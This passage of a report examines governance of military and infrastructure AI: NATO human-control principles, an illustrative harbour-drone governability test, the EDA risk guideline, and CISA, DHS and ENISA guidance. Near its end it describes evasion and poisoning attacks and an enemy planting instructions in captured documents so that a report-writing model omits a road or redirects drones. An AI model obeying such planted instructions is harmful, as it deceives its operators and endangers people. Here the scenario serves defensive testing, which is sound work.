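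The report also presents a "holistic bowtie model", which connects the person and the machine to their organisation, society, the Earth and space. Several members of the group had already published the model in a book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). It is a useful reminder that a tired crew or a badly run headquarters can undermine a well-designed control panel, but a navy writing a contract will get more from the requirements with the blanks.

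The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare* summarises a symposium whose 180 participants called for ways to measure human control. Boardman and McNeish list two unsolved problems. People may control each drone separately but lose control when many AI systems interact, and a crew may have to reassess its control during an operation when conditions change.

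### From governability to a pass mark

Governability is a good example because it applies whatever caused the classifier's mistake. An operator who can overrule the harbour drone's classifier can correct it whether the cause is fog or a deck painted by an attacker. The navy might turn the principle into the following entries. All figures in the entries and the explanation that follows them are illustrative.

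| Step | Entry for the harbour drone |
|---|---|
| Principle | Governability: people can step in when the system shows unintended behaviour |
| System | Harbour drone with version 4.2 of its image classifier, watching one harbour entrance |
| Requirement | When the classifier wrongly labels an approaching boat harmless, a trained operator can overrule it and have the drone tracking the boat again within 30 seconds |
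| Test | 20 operators each watch 15 approaching boats, 3 of them hostile boats that the screen shows as "fishing boat" |
| Pass threshold | The drone is tracking all 60 hostile boats again within 30 seconds, and operators wrongly overrule the label on no more than 12 of the 240 real fishing boats |
| Record | Software version, date, place, weather, time taken for each boat, every failure, and the names of the testers and of the official who accepted the result |

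The 30-second limit is based on how soon an approaching boat could reach the harbour barrier. Suppose the drone first detects a boat 1,500 metres from the barrier. At 30 knots, the boat covers about 15 metres a second and reaches the barrier after roughly 97 seconds. If the guard boat's crew needs 60 seconds to respond, about 37 seconds remain for the operator and the drone, so a 30-second limit leaves a margin of about 7 seconds.

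The navy can work this out without asking the manufacturer, and it should do so before the first meeting. Otherwise, an engineer who knows that the drone takes 40 seconds to turn around may suggest 45 seconds as a realistic limit. That would sound like technical advice, but the guard boat would arrive too late under that limit.

The test includes fishing boats because an operator could otherwise pass by overruling every label. The testers tell the operators that hostile boats may appear, but not how many. They also make the software show the wrong label on purpose, to find out what happens after the classifier fails. A separate test, under the reliability principle, measures how often it fails.

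The test requires 60 trials without a failure because a small test proves very little. Suppose the drone and its operators succeed 95% of the time. They would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting through ten trials without a failure, but less than a 5% chance of getting through 60. Passing the 60-trial test is therefore good evidence that the true success rate is higher than 95%.

That calculation treats the trials as independent, which isn't quite true when each operator does three. It also applies only to the full mix of conditions. If each operator meets one hostile boat in clear weather, one in fog and one at dusk, there are only 20 trials in fog, and the same drone would pass those about 36% of the time. A navy that worries mainly about fog needs 60 trials in fog.

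The operator also needs a working radio link, and an attacker may jam it. Boardman and McNeish point out that people may then have to exercise control in advance, by setting limits on what the system can do. The navy could also require that if the drone loses contact for five seconds, it stays with the last boat it detected and the shore station sounds an alarm. Testers can check this by jamming the link.

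The record matters most when the system changes. If the manufacturer retrains the classifier or redesigns the operator's screen, the old result no longer applies to the drone in service, and the record should show which tests the navy has to repeat. An inspector should also be able to find the failed runs, because a record of only the last attempt is misleading if the manufacturer failed twice before passing.

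This test is still too optimistic because one in five of the boats its operators see is hostile, whereas a sailor on a real night watch may go a year without seeing a hostile boat and stop paying attention. The navy could check for this by occasionally showing a false label during ordinary patrols and timing the response.

### The MITRE teams on adoption and security

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, led two NATO teams on AI from March 2023. One worked on adopting AI faster and the other on securing it, according to Trifiletti's *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*. Both were exploratory teams, which last a year and need the support of at least two countries. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed these two, and participating countries chose which experts to send.

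The adoption team started from a MITRE questionnaire that measures how ready an organisation is for AI, including whether it has data, trained staff and a budget for maintenance. Before a navy buys a drone, for example, it should know whether it can pay to retest the drone after each update.

The security team started with ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of methods that attackers use against AI systems, which more than 80 organisations had helped to develop. The team planned to share information on threats and vulnerabilities in protected form, improve defences and develop red-teaming, in which friendly specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The harbour drone's testers could use a catalogue like this to choose attacks that somebody has already used instead of inventing their own.

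Trifiletti's article, which MITRE published, describes plans but reports no findings. NATO intended to use the teams' results in its next AI strategy. The 2024 revision puts more weight on testing, but its public summary doesn't credit either team, so their influence on it is plausible but unproven.

Tien Pham, a MITRE employee, served on the NATO panel that oversees such teams and helped to propose both of these. Four of his colleagues then led them, and the security team's work was closely tied to MITRE's catalogue. MITRE does not sell drones, and its catalogue may well have been the best available. But the case shows that an organisation can shape a group's agenda by bringing a proposal, a leader and a tool when nobody else does.

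### Different Allies, different thresholds

Each Ally applies the principles through its own procedures. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) gives a public overview of the ministry's arrangements for governance, risk management, training and accountability. In the United States, Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI Toolkit* lists many questions for project teams. Teams should address those labelled "GATE" before moving to the next stage of development. A gate is stronger than a general promise because it can delay a project, although teams may need to adapt the gates to their own work.

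National procedures can work well as long as each country uses its own equipment. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, describes two Allies sharing a system that proposes a lethal action faster than a person can properly review it. Oktenli argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making the machines work together but hasn't settled whose threshold applies or who is accountable if the Allies disagree.

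Suppose a Dutch drone passes a target to a Polish gun. One country's rules might allow the gun to fire after an automatic check, while the other's require an officer to confirm each target (both rules are invented for this example). Both could be consistent with NATO's demand for "appropriate human-machine interaction", but an engineer programming the connection needs to know which rule to implement.

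Oktenli proposes that each participating state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the system enters service. This is a good idea even if the Allies can't agree on a common rule, because they would discover the conflict before an attack rather than during one. They would still have to choose which threshold to apply. The stricter one is the simplest choice, but it might leave a ship undefended against a missile that arrives before the officer can answer.

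### Has the United States moved away from the principles?

The largest difference may now be between the United States and Europe. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), a think tank in Estonia, argued in a brief on 24 November that the second Trump administration has "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. According to the brief, Europeans had assumed that the American weapons they bought would continue to comply with the agreed principles.

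The centre relies on two American documents, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 and the Pentagon's new AI strategy. It reads both as calling for the armed forces to adopt frontier AI faster and for models to be protected from Chinese influence. In its view, the US increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europe is more concerned with making military AI safe, transparent and accountable.

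The memorandum's aims are weaker evidence of a break with NATO than the centre suggests. NATO's 2021 strategy also aimed to speed up AI adoption and protect Allied technology, and in 2024 the Allies called it vital to use new AI technologies "as soon as possible" where applicable. The rejection of constraints, however, would be a real departure if it means that American forces skip tests or remove people's ability to intervene.

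The Pentagon's guidance for project teams still refers to the department's AI Ethical Principles, but some of its ethical language appears to have been cut. Tradewind AI now offers an "AI Assurance Toolkit" that is meant to keep projects in line with those principles, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and which NATO's wording on governability closely follows. A nearly identical page on Tradewind AI is titled "Responsible AI Toolkit", apparently the older name. The assurance version replaces "responsible AI best practices" with "AI assurance best practices", and it mentions only potential risks where the other page offers help with "potential risks and ethical considerations".

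The language of ethics is less prominent, but the principles and the self-assessment remain. This supports a narrower claim than the centre's: the US has changed its emphasis, but outsiders can't yet tell how much it has changed its tests. Nor does a toolkit on a website prove that project teams use it, particularly if their superiors reward speed.

American officers also disagree with each other. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons used the looser phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

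The case for speed is serious. China will not wait for NATO to finish a certification standard, and the board's record since 2023 suggests that this could take a long time. Delay can also harm people, because a harbour with no drone may miss more boats than one with an imperfect drone. Rapid updates can also improve security. If an attacker finds a new paint pattern every month, a classifier that takes two years to certify will be out of date before it is first used.

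These are good arguments for making tests faster, but much weaker ones for running fewer tests. The harbour drone's test with 300 boats would take days or weeks, and testers could simulate many of the boats. A force that updates its software every month needs a test it can repeat every month, or it won't know whether the new version is worse than the previous one.

The centre's wider aim is for Europe to build its own AI industry, so a large transatlantic gap suits its argument. But its warning about purchases is sound even if the gap is small. A European navy that buys an American drone shouldn't assume that the US government interprets "governability" the same way it does. The navy can write the 30 seconds into the contract, run the test with its own operators and refuse any update that comes without a new test result.

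## Assessing the risk of a military AI system with the European Defence Agency's guideline

An army or navy has to work out what might go wrong with an AI system before it can write a pass mark into a contract. The European Defence Agency, the EU body that helps member states' defence ministries develop equipment together, has published a method for doing this. A working group of mostly company staff wrote it, and the agency does not require ministries to use it.

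### Who wrote the guideline

In September 2023 the European Defence Agency held a workshop on trusted AI. More than 200 people attended, and companies and researchers sent in 50 proposals. The main result was a volunteer working group called Trustworthiness for AI in Defence. The agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), the group's main white paper, lists 42 members. Of these, 28 worked for companies, eight for universities or research institutes, and four for the defence ministries of Italy, Spain and Romania. The other two came from the agency and the EU's diplomatic service.

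Thales had five members in the group and Airbus had four, so these two manufacturers had more than twice as many members as all the ministries combined. None of the listed members came from the French or German ministry. Manufacturers have less reason than ministries to insist on strict limits, and the group's list of risks sets no maximum error rates.

Six subgroups drafted their parts in parallel, and the group then harmonised and edited the text. The EU's defence ministries approved it in December 2024, and the agency published it on 9 May 2025 with six annexes.

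### Why the EU AI Act leaves room for it

Finabel (2026), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, explains that the EU AI Act's requirements for an AI system depend on how risky its application is. A program that screens job applicants therefore faces stricter rules than a spam filter.

These rules do not apply to an AI system that a company sells, or a government uses, exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, which gave governments a legal argument for the exclusion. As a result, no EU authority checks how an army assesses its AI. The army must still obey national law and the law of armed conflict. Neither is likely to explain how to rate the risk that an image classifier fails in snow, but the agency's guideline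 offers a procedure for doing so.

The Act's exclusion applies only to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover border police who start using an army's software to spot vehicles. A company that sells the same product to both has to comply with the Act for its civilian customers. The working group's section on complying with both civilian and military rules offers little help, as it consists of five rough notes, including the question of how to enable the use of AI in peacetime. A company that may sell to both should keep the required records from the start, since it may be unable to reconstruct them when the police place an order.

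The guideline has no legal force of its own. The European Defence Agency calls the white paper "food for thought" and states that its recommendations do not bind member states. A ministry can still require a supplier to follow the guideline through a contract.

### How the method works

The steps are spread across the white paper and its annexes, so an assessor has to put them together.

The assessor begins by describing a scenario, including what the system is for, who uses it and at what level of command, and whom it affects, including allies, neutral civilians and opponents. The assessor also defines the "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which the AI is supposed to work, such as a drone's altitude and the weather. An enemy can change a military system's conditions on purpose, whereas an airliner's seldom change without warning.

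The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) lists risks under 19 headings, which cover design, development, deployment and the people who use the system. Nearly every entry describes the possible damage, the properties to measure (such as reliability and robustness) and some countermeasures. The agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) defines 45 of these properties. The countermeasures fall into 16 classes, from collecting more varied data to training staff for when the AI fails.

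The buyer should complete this assessment before the critical design review, the meeting where the buyer and manufacturer examine the detailed design. Moving a camera on a drawing costs far less than moving it on 200 finished drones. For each risk, the design should include a countermeasure and a way to measure whether it works. Testers then take those measurements during the finished system's acceptance tests.

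Finally, the "stakeholders" decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The European Defence Agency notes that military AI, unlike some civilian AI, usually requires a formal transfer of risk from the supplier to the user, because the use of force belongs to the state. A ministry should therefore name the official who accepts the risk, since the term "stakeholders" does not identify one.

The risk annex contains no scale for likelihood or impact, so assessors have to supply their own. The white paper describes risk only in general terms, as a trade-off between likelihood and impact, and refers to safety scales for industry, cars and aircraft. The European Defence Agency's *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples Annex* (2025) tells developers to create a "risk quantification table" but doesn't provide one.

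### A worked assessment

Suppose an army wants software that finds vehicles in images from reconnaissance drones and labels each one "military", "civilian" or "unknown". An analyst checks the labelled vehicles and reports the military ones to a brigade, which decides where to send its troops. There are too many images for the analyst to also check those in which the software finds no vehicles.

The risk headings and properties below come from the agency's annexes. The scales, ratings and test results are all illustrative.

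The army rates likelihood from 1 to 5 by the share of cases in which the failure happens. A 1 means less than 0.1%, 2 up to 1%, 3 up to 5%, 4 up to 20%, and 5 more than 20%. For attacks, the army assumes that the enemy will try, and rates the chance that the attack succeeds. Impact is 1 for a few minutes lost, 2 for a delayed mission, 3 for a failed mission, 4 for deaths among the army's own soldiers, and 5 for civilian deaths. The army multiplies likelihood by impact to get a risk score. A project manager may accept a score up to 6, but a score from 8 to 12 needs written acceptance from a named general. The army may not use the software if the score is 15 or above.

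| Risk | What could happen | Properties to measure | Before | After one measure | After a further measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data unlike the real world | Software trained in summer misses vehicles in snow | Bias, reliability, reproducibility | 5 × 4 = 20 | Add winter images: 4 × 4 = 16 | Send unfamiliar images to the analyst: 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Evasion attack | A printed net hides a missile launcher from the software but not from a person | Explainability, reliability | 5 × 4 = 20 | Train on vehicles under such nets: 4 × 4 = 16 | Check "empty" roads by radar: 4 × 3 = 12 |
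| Poisoning attack | Somebody mislabels launchers in the training images | Explainability, reliability | 3 × 4 = 12 | Verify the images' origin and remove suspect ones: 2 × 4 = 8 | None |
| Biased model | The software labels farmers' pick-up trucks "military" | Bias | 4 × 5 = 20 | Have experts correct the training images: 3 × 5 = 15 | Require a second image before reporting a pick-up: 2 × 5 = 10 |
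| Data drift | New vehicle models appear, and the software labels them "unknown" | Explainability, maintainability, reliability, robustness | 4 × 2 = 8 | Monitor the results: 4 × 2 = 8 | Retrain every month: 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Hardware failure | The ground station's computer breaks down | Maintainability, availability | 3 × 3 = 9 | Install a second computer: 1 × 3 = 3 | None |
| Loss of skills | The software is down, and analysts have forgotten how to search images themselves | Transparency | 4 × 4 = 16 | Practise every month without the software: 2 × 4 = 8 | None |

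The ratings for snow come from a test with 200 military vehicles. The software misses 60 of them, or 30%. After training with winter images, it misses 16, or 8%. The developers then add a check that sends images unlike the training data to the analyst, who finds ten of the 16. The other six, or 3% of the 200, go unnoticed.

The check also creates work. If the drones send 6,000 images a day and the software flags one in ten as unfamiliar, the analyst has 600 more images to search. At ten seconds each, that takes an hour and 40 minutes a day. An army shouldn't claim the lower rating unless it has an analyst free to do this work.

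The radar check, the army's own addition, reduces the impact without improving the software. Troops who learn of a launcher from the radar can turn back, so the brigade loses a mission instead of soldiers. Monitoring for data drift doesn't change the rating by itself, because somebody has to act on the results.

Three of the seven risks would have kept the software out of use without the further measures. With these measures, the software can be used once the general accepts five of the risks in writing. This written acceptance is the most valuable part of the exercise, because the general now knows that the software misses vehicles in snow, and so can order patrols to be more careful in winter.

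The general also needs to know what the army would lose by refusing the software. The white paper has a separate impact analysis for this, which classifies each effect as an opportunity, a risk or neutral. If the alternative is to send soldiers down the road to look, the software may save lives even though it misses some vehicles. The analysis doesn't combine the effects into a total, so the general still has to weigh them against each other.

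### When the enemy changes the test overnight

An assessment like this can go out of date overnight. The European Defence Agency gives the example of an enemy who covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation after dark. By morning, the software on a fighter aircraft no longer recognises them, and the air force has to retrain it before the next mission, with no time to repeat the full assessment. The working group concludes that developers and certification authorities need to invent a faster procedure.

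The group's ten-stage development process conflicts with this. As the European Defence Agency describes it, any change to software in service sends the software back to the integration stage or earlier for new tests and a review. Both positions are reasonable, but a squadron doesn't have time to follow both before dawn.

An army can prepare a compromise in advance. The same annex recommends a "golden data set", a fixed collection of examples on which developers test every version of a model. The army could add a few dozen images of the new camouflage to this set and require each overnight update to pass the test. If the update fails, the old version stays in service and crews receive a warning about what it can't detect. The full assessment then follows within a set number of days.

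### Where two assessors would disagree

Suppose two assessors agree that the software misses 3% of vehicles in snow. The first gives this a likelihood of 3. The second notes that the drones pass about 40 military vehicles in a winter month, so the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%, if the misses are independent. The second assessor therefore gives a likelihood of 5, which raises the final result from 12 to 20. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but the first rated the chance of missing a particular vehicle, while the second rated the chance of missing at least one in a month. The annex doesn't specify which to use, so the army has to choose before anyone starts rating.

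Assessors may also put the same danger under different headings. Branches over a missile battery, for example, could count as an evasion attack, as data drift or as data that doesn't reflect the real world. The annex recommends training on manipulated images and building in defences against an evasion attack, but monitoring and retraining for drift, so an assessor who chooses drift may never consider what the enemy will try next.

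The white paper contains passages that support both sides of that argument. One section treats overnight camouflage as a reason to reinvent certification. Another calls painting tanks pink "a very remote concern" while AI still can't manage basic tasks, such as driving across country without satellite navigation. Separate subgroups may have written the two passages. The army shouldn't rely on the second, more relaxed passage for software meant to find things an enemy wants to hide.

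Harm to civilians is harder to rate. In the worked example, the risk to farmers falls to 10, and a general may accept it. But the white paper's ethics chapter recommends a design method that treats any threat to a core value as high risk, however unlikely it is. The illustrative scale also contains a moral choice, since it ranks a civilian's death above a soldier's. A ministry should make such choices openly and not leave them to the engineer who fills in the table.

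If developers can't remove a bias, the annex's fallback is to accept it and publish the training data. That might work for a civilian product, but few armies would publish their reconnaissance images.

The European Defence Agency lists no metric for 14 of the 45 properties, including autonomy, predictability and the AI's ability to protect itself, so measurement can't settle every dispute. Some of the metrics it does list are a poor fit. For governability, whose definition comes from NATO's principles, the suggestions include system uptime and satisfaction surveys. The closest to a useful test is the time needed to respond to an incident, but it doesn't show whether an operator can overrule a wrong label within seconds. For loss of skills, the risk annex recommends measuring transparency, which mostly concerns how well the developer documents and explains the system. Analysts could still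 lose the ability to find a lorry in a photograph, even if the system were perfectly documented. A better test would be to give them 100 images without the software and count what they miss.

The impact analysis is also inconsistent. Under its instructions, an effect is neutral if there is no noticeable gain, but in one of its examples, replacing ordinary software with AI "without any function gain" counts as a risk. The example is more sensible than the rule, because the AI would add new ways to fail without giving the army any benefit.

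The simplest remedy is for two people to rate every risk separately and then compare results. When their ratings differ by two points or more, the cause is usually an unclear scale or missing evidence, and the army can fix either before the design review. One of the two should work for neither the manufacturer nor the office that wants the software.

### Models from outside suppliers

The worked example assumes that the army can see the training images, but it will often buy a finished model from a company that keeps the images secret.

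Such a buyer can still test how the model behaves. The European Defence Agency describes a toolkit from the German company IABG that needs labelled images, details of the test scenarios and a way to run the model. It can measure the model's accuracy, how altered images affect it, and whether it assigns low confidence to answers that are likely to be wrong. Most of these tests don't need access to the model's inner workings. IABG and the software company Ansys each had a member in the working group. The annex has a section on each company's products but only a sentence on each of the other commercial tools. Buyers should therefore treat it as a starting point for comparing products, not as a recommendation.

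Testing from outside is a weak way to detect poisoning because the tests may never include the hidden trigger. The annex's countermeasures are to verify where the training data came from and to remove malicious examples, but a buyer who receives only the finished model can do neither, so the poisoning risk in the worked example would stay at 12. To lower it, the army needs a contract that gives access to the supplier's data records, either to the army itself or to an inspector both sides trust.

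A foreign supplier adds the risk of dependence. The European Defence Agency lists 15 hazards to "sovereignty", a state's ability to assess, decide and act for itself. They include supply chains that an adversary could exploit and the failure of a single critical supplier. The group doesn't propose banning non-European AI. A ministry might accept such a system if, for example, an independent monitor can detect unintended behaviour.

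A monitor is a sensible safeguard against hidden faults, but it can't help if the supplier stops sending updates. The properties annex has no metric for sovereignty, and the group recommends that the agency maintain a database of "sovereign" AI technologies. Many of the group's members came from European manufacturers, which could gain from such a list if ministries bought only from it. A more neutral measure would be how many months the army could keep running and retraining the software without its supplier.

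### General-purpose models and agents

The guideline works best for systems with one narrow task, such as finding vehicles. General-purpose models, which can both write plans and summarise reports, are much harder to assess with it because nobody can list everything they might do.

The working group recommends, as future work, that Europe develop a standard evaluation for general-purpose AI in mission planning, threat analysis and decision support, covering accuracy, transparency, robustness and compliance with the law. It also warns that language models can produce fabricated information, but the 19 risk headings include neither this problem nor prompt injection. The gap has become more serious since the group finished writing in 2024, because the US military has now arranged to run general-purpose models on classified networks.

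The guideline's closest material on AI agents concerns autonomous systems in general. The European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) includes autonomous cyber defence among its nine cases. The white paper also argues that the more autonomous a system is, the more its safety depends on "runtime assurance", which means watching the system while it operates and having a response ready, such as switching to a backup. But the group lists the question of when a person may safely hand over authority to a machine as a research topic.

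An army can still use the method if it adds its own headings. Suppose it connects a language model to the vehicle-finding software to write the brigade's daily report. The model might report a convoy that doesn't exist, so every vehicle in the report should link to an image the analyst can open. If the model also reads captured documents, an enemy could plant an instruction in one of them to leave a certain road out of the report. The army can test for this by planting such instructions itself.

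If the model is also allowed to redirect the drones, the same planted instruction could send them away from the road. The assessor then has to list every action the agent can take and rate each one separately. If nobody can rate an action with confidence, the army should remove the agent's permission to take it.

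## Writing AI guidance for operators of critical infrastructure

An army can refuse a supplier's software until its own testers approve it, but a water utility with 20 employees has no testers and depends on guidance that others publish. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. A failed AI model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but one at a water utility could interrupt the water supply.

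Government agencies, a board of chief executives and a standing panel of experts have each written advice on AI in critical infrastructure, but the documents are very different.

### Four principles from nine agencies

The most practical of these documents is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA and its Australian counterpart wrote it in collaboration with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents.

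CISA also thanks the oil company BP, five firms that sell network or security products (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) and some unnamed Australian infrastructure operators for their contributions. Security firms' help is valuable because they see attacks on many customers. But BP, the only operator named, has far more engineers than a rural waterworks.

| Principle | What an operator should do differently |
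|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how the system can fail, agree with suppliers who is responsible for what, and keep staff able to work without it |
| Consider AI use in the operational technology domain | Check whether simpler technology would do the job, control where operating data goes, and make suppliers disclose the AI in their products |
| Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | Give people clear responsibilities, include AI in existing security audits, and test it away from live equipment first |
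| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Log what the AI does, involve a person in critical decisions, and have a way to bypass the AI |

All of this is voluntary.

### Adding AI to pump control

Suppose a water utility with 50 pumps fills a hilltop tank that supplies a town. A supplier offers software that forecasts the town's demand and runs the pumps when electricity is cheapest. The figures that follow are illustrative.

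The utility should first ask whether it needs AI. It spends $400,000 a year on electricity for pumping. A timer that runs the pumps at night would save $40,000. The AI would save $60,000 but cost $30,000 a year to license and maintain, so the timer is the better buy. The answer may be different if electricity prices change every hour. In a similar exercise from CISA, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures and sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime.

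If the AI still looks worthwhile, the utility has to decide how to connect it. The agencies prefer arrangements that push data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. This works well for software that only gives advice, because it can receive the pumps' data and recommend a schedule, which an employee then enters by hand. It doesn't work for software that runs the pumps from the supplier's cloud, because its commands have to get back into the network. The utility could instead run a small model on a controller inside the pumping station, which some modern controllers allow. A small utility should probably start with software that only gives advice.

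CISA recommends that operators negotiating a contract find out where the model runs, restrict what the supplier may do with their data, and keep the ability to switch AI features off. The supplier should also warn its customers if it learns that the AI can give bad advice. These are good terms, but a utility with 50 pumps has little power to demand them from a multinational company. It would do better to negotiate jointly with neighbouring utilities.

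Testing starts on equipment that does not supply customers. At this stage, the agencies say, operators should compare false alarms with how often real faults occur. Say the software also checks each pump daily for signs of failure, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault, or about 18 faults a year. If the software catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy pumps, it produces about 16 correct alarms and 365 false ones. Only one alarm in 23 is real, so staff will soon stop responding.

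Once the software controls real pumps, human oversight is enough for some failures but not for others. If the AI wrongly stops the pumps when the tank holds 1,200 cubic metres and the town uses 300 an hour, staff have four hours to notice before the tank is empty. But if it switches a large pump on and off rapidly, the pressure surges can burst a pipe before anyone reaches the control room. The utility therefore needs a fixed limit on pump starts in the ordinary controller, where the AI can't change it. It also needs a second source of information about the tank, such as a separate pressure gauge, to reveal a false level reading. If an attacker alters the reading so that the tank appears full, the AI will stop the pumps and the operator's screen will look normal.

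The utility should then decide when the old controls take over, such as when the tank falls below 40% or the AI sends nothing for five minutes. Staff should practise running the pumps by hand, because the agencies expect people who rely on AI to lose that skill. The agencies also advise that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions, which rules out asking a chatbot whether it is safe to restart a pump.

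The principles contain less guidance on what to do after a break-in. In *Ensuring AI is Working For You ... Securely*, a collection of industry reactions, Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens praises the guidance but finds little in it on containing an AI system that an attacker already controls. His company sells products for containing attacks, so he has an interest in pointing out this gap, but he is partly right. The one-way data flows that the agencies prefer would help keep an intruder in the AI system away from physical equipment such as pumps. But the agencies mostly tell operators to write their own response steps into their incident plans, including a way to bypass the AI, and refer them to a separate CISA playbook on sharing information about incidents.

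The agencies also assume a large staff. They recommend involving the chief executive, the head of information security, specialists in AI and operational technology, and a cybersecurity team. At a small utility, one person may do most of these jobs. That person would benefit from knowing which measures to take first, but the principles don't rank them.

### A board of chief executives

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required the US Department of Homeland Security to create a more prominent group, the AI Safety and Security Board. It also required the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to evaluate AI's risks to that sector, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

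In April 2024 the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced 22 members and became the chair. Thirteen ran companies, ten of them technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. The other three companies were Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. Six members came from civil-rights groups, research organisations and a university. The remaining three were the White House science adviser, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. No member ran a hospital or a water company, though the city of Seattle owns its water and electricity utilities.

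The department published the result in November 2024 as a voluntary framework that gives five parties their own responsibilities.

| Party | Main responsibilities | What this could mean for the pump software |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Secure data centres, control access, watch for suspicious activity | Detect a stranger logging in to the supplier's account |
| AI developers | Design models securely, test them for dangerous abilities and failures, support independent assessment | Test whether false sensor readings can stop the pumps |
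| Infrastructure operators | Maintain cybersecurity, protect customer data, monitor the AI's performance and share the results | Tell the developer that forecasts fail in heatwaves |
| Civil society, including universities | Research how to evaluate AI, help to develop standards | Publish a test that any utility can use |
| Government | Support research and standards, use AI responsibly, cooperate with other countries | Pay for a shared test site |

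Dividing the work is a sound idea, and the agencies' principles mostly leave it to the operator. When the pump software fails, the utility, the developer and the cloud company may each believe that one of the others was supposed to check it. The board was also well placed to agree on who does what, since it included the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, who could commit their own companies. But the framework set no deadlines or pass marks, so nobody could show that a developer had neglected its share.

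On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees. The board had existed for less than nine months, and its framework had been out for about two. Operators can still follow the framework, but there is no longer a board to update it or ask the companies what they have done.

### The ENISA Advisory Group

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a permanent Advisory Group. Under EU law its members represent technology companies, operators of essential services, small businesses, consumers and academics, among others. In June 2025 the group published a 13-author opinion, *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira et al., 2025). It arranges its advice under the headings of ENISA's work programme, which is useful because most recommendations then fall to a team that already has a related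 task.

Several of the group's recommendations would help a small waterworks. The group wants ENISA to produce a simple risk worksheet for organisations without a security department, and a single grid that combines the AI security requirements of several EU laws. It also proposes standard contract clauses, which would give the utility with 50 pumps some of the bargaining power it lacks. Finally, it recommends that Cyber Europe, ENISA's large exercise, include AI incidents, such as an attacker manipulating a supplier's model and thereby affecting all of the supplier's customers.

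The group may not advise ENISA on cybersecurity certification, because EU law excludes that subject. It changed the heading to "technical guidance on evaluation processes" and recommended minimum security standards under that heading. It also suggested that a European body might order changes to an unsafe AI system, as the aviation safety agency does for aircraft.

The opinion does not bind ENISA, and it contains dozens of recommendations with no order of priority, so a busy agency can easily choose only the convenient ones. The European think tank interface notes that new EU laws have greatly increased ENISA's workload and asks whether the agency has the means to cope.

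The group also limited its subject to protecting AI systems, and moved attacks that use AI, and AI for defence, to an annex of 19 ideas for later. A year later, one of those postponed subjects had become urgent, and in July 2026 ENISA (2026) published recommendations on "machine-speed threats" for national authorities, policymakers, defenders and service providers. It described them as a first set that it would refine. ENISA thanks the Advisory Group, along with industry representatives, the open-source community and several official networks. The agency was evidently still listening to the group, but the acknowledgement doesn't show whether it adopted anything from the 2025 opinion.

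Joint drafting by agencies has worked best for utilities that need instructions, partly because the drafters' jobs don't depend on one minister. An advisory group is more useful earlier, when an agency is deciding what to write. A board of executives makes sense mainly when the companies themselves have to make commitments, which need deadlines.

### Operators form their own alliance

Some large operators are organising themselves rather than waiting for the government. In February 2026, nine companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a non-profit that grew out of an older working group for energy, finance and telecommunications. The Alliance lists its founding members as AIG, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, JPMorganChase, Lumen Technologies, Mastercard, Southern Company and Xcel Energy.

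In May, Utility Dive reported that the alliance wanted to use the following 18 months to map how sectors depend on one another and work out who makes decisions when several emergencies happen together, such as a hurricane and a cyberattack. The alliance also planned to support the government against attackers and advise on legislation. AI is not one of these four areas, but it fits into the mapping work. If an electricity company and a water utility use the same AI model from the same cloud provider, one failure could stop both, and neither company's own risk assessment would show that shared dependence.

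The alliance is a reasonable response to government cuts, but it can't replace everything the operators have lost. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Utility Dive that without federal oversight such groups lack government intelligence and protection from antitrust law. The founders include no water company or hospital. The alliance's leaders want members with the resources to contribute, and plan to consult small utilities rather than rely on them. Ben Flatgard, its chairman, expects to learn from small utilities because many are good at handling crises, but that will happen only if somebody pays for their time.

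Operators may soon have too many groups to choose from. HSToday's *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches* (2026) reports that a second industry-run body for several sectors appeared in April. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health sector's information-sharing centre, warned that the alliance could confuse operators if it duplicated or bypassed centres like his.

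### Should AI become a critical infrastructure sector?

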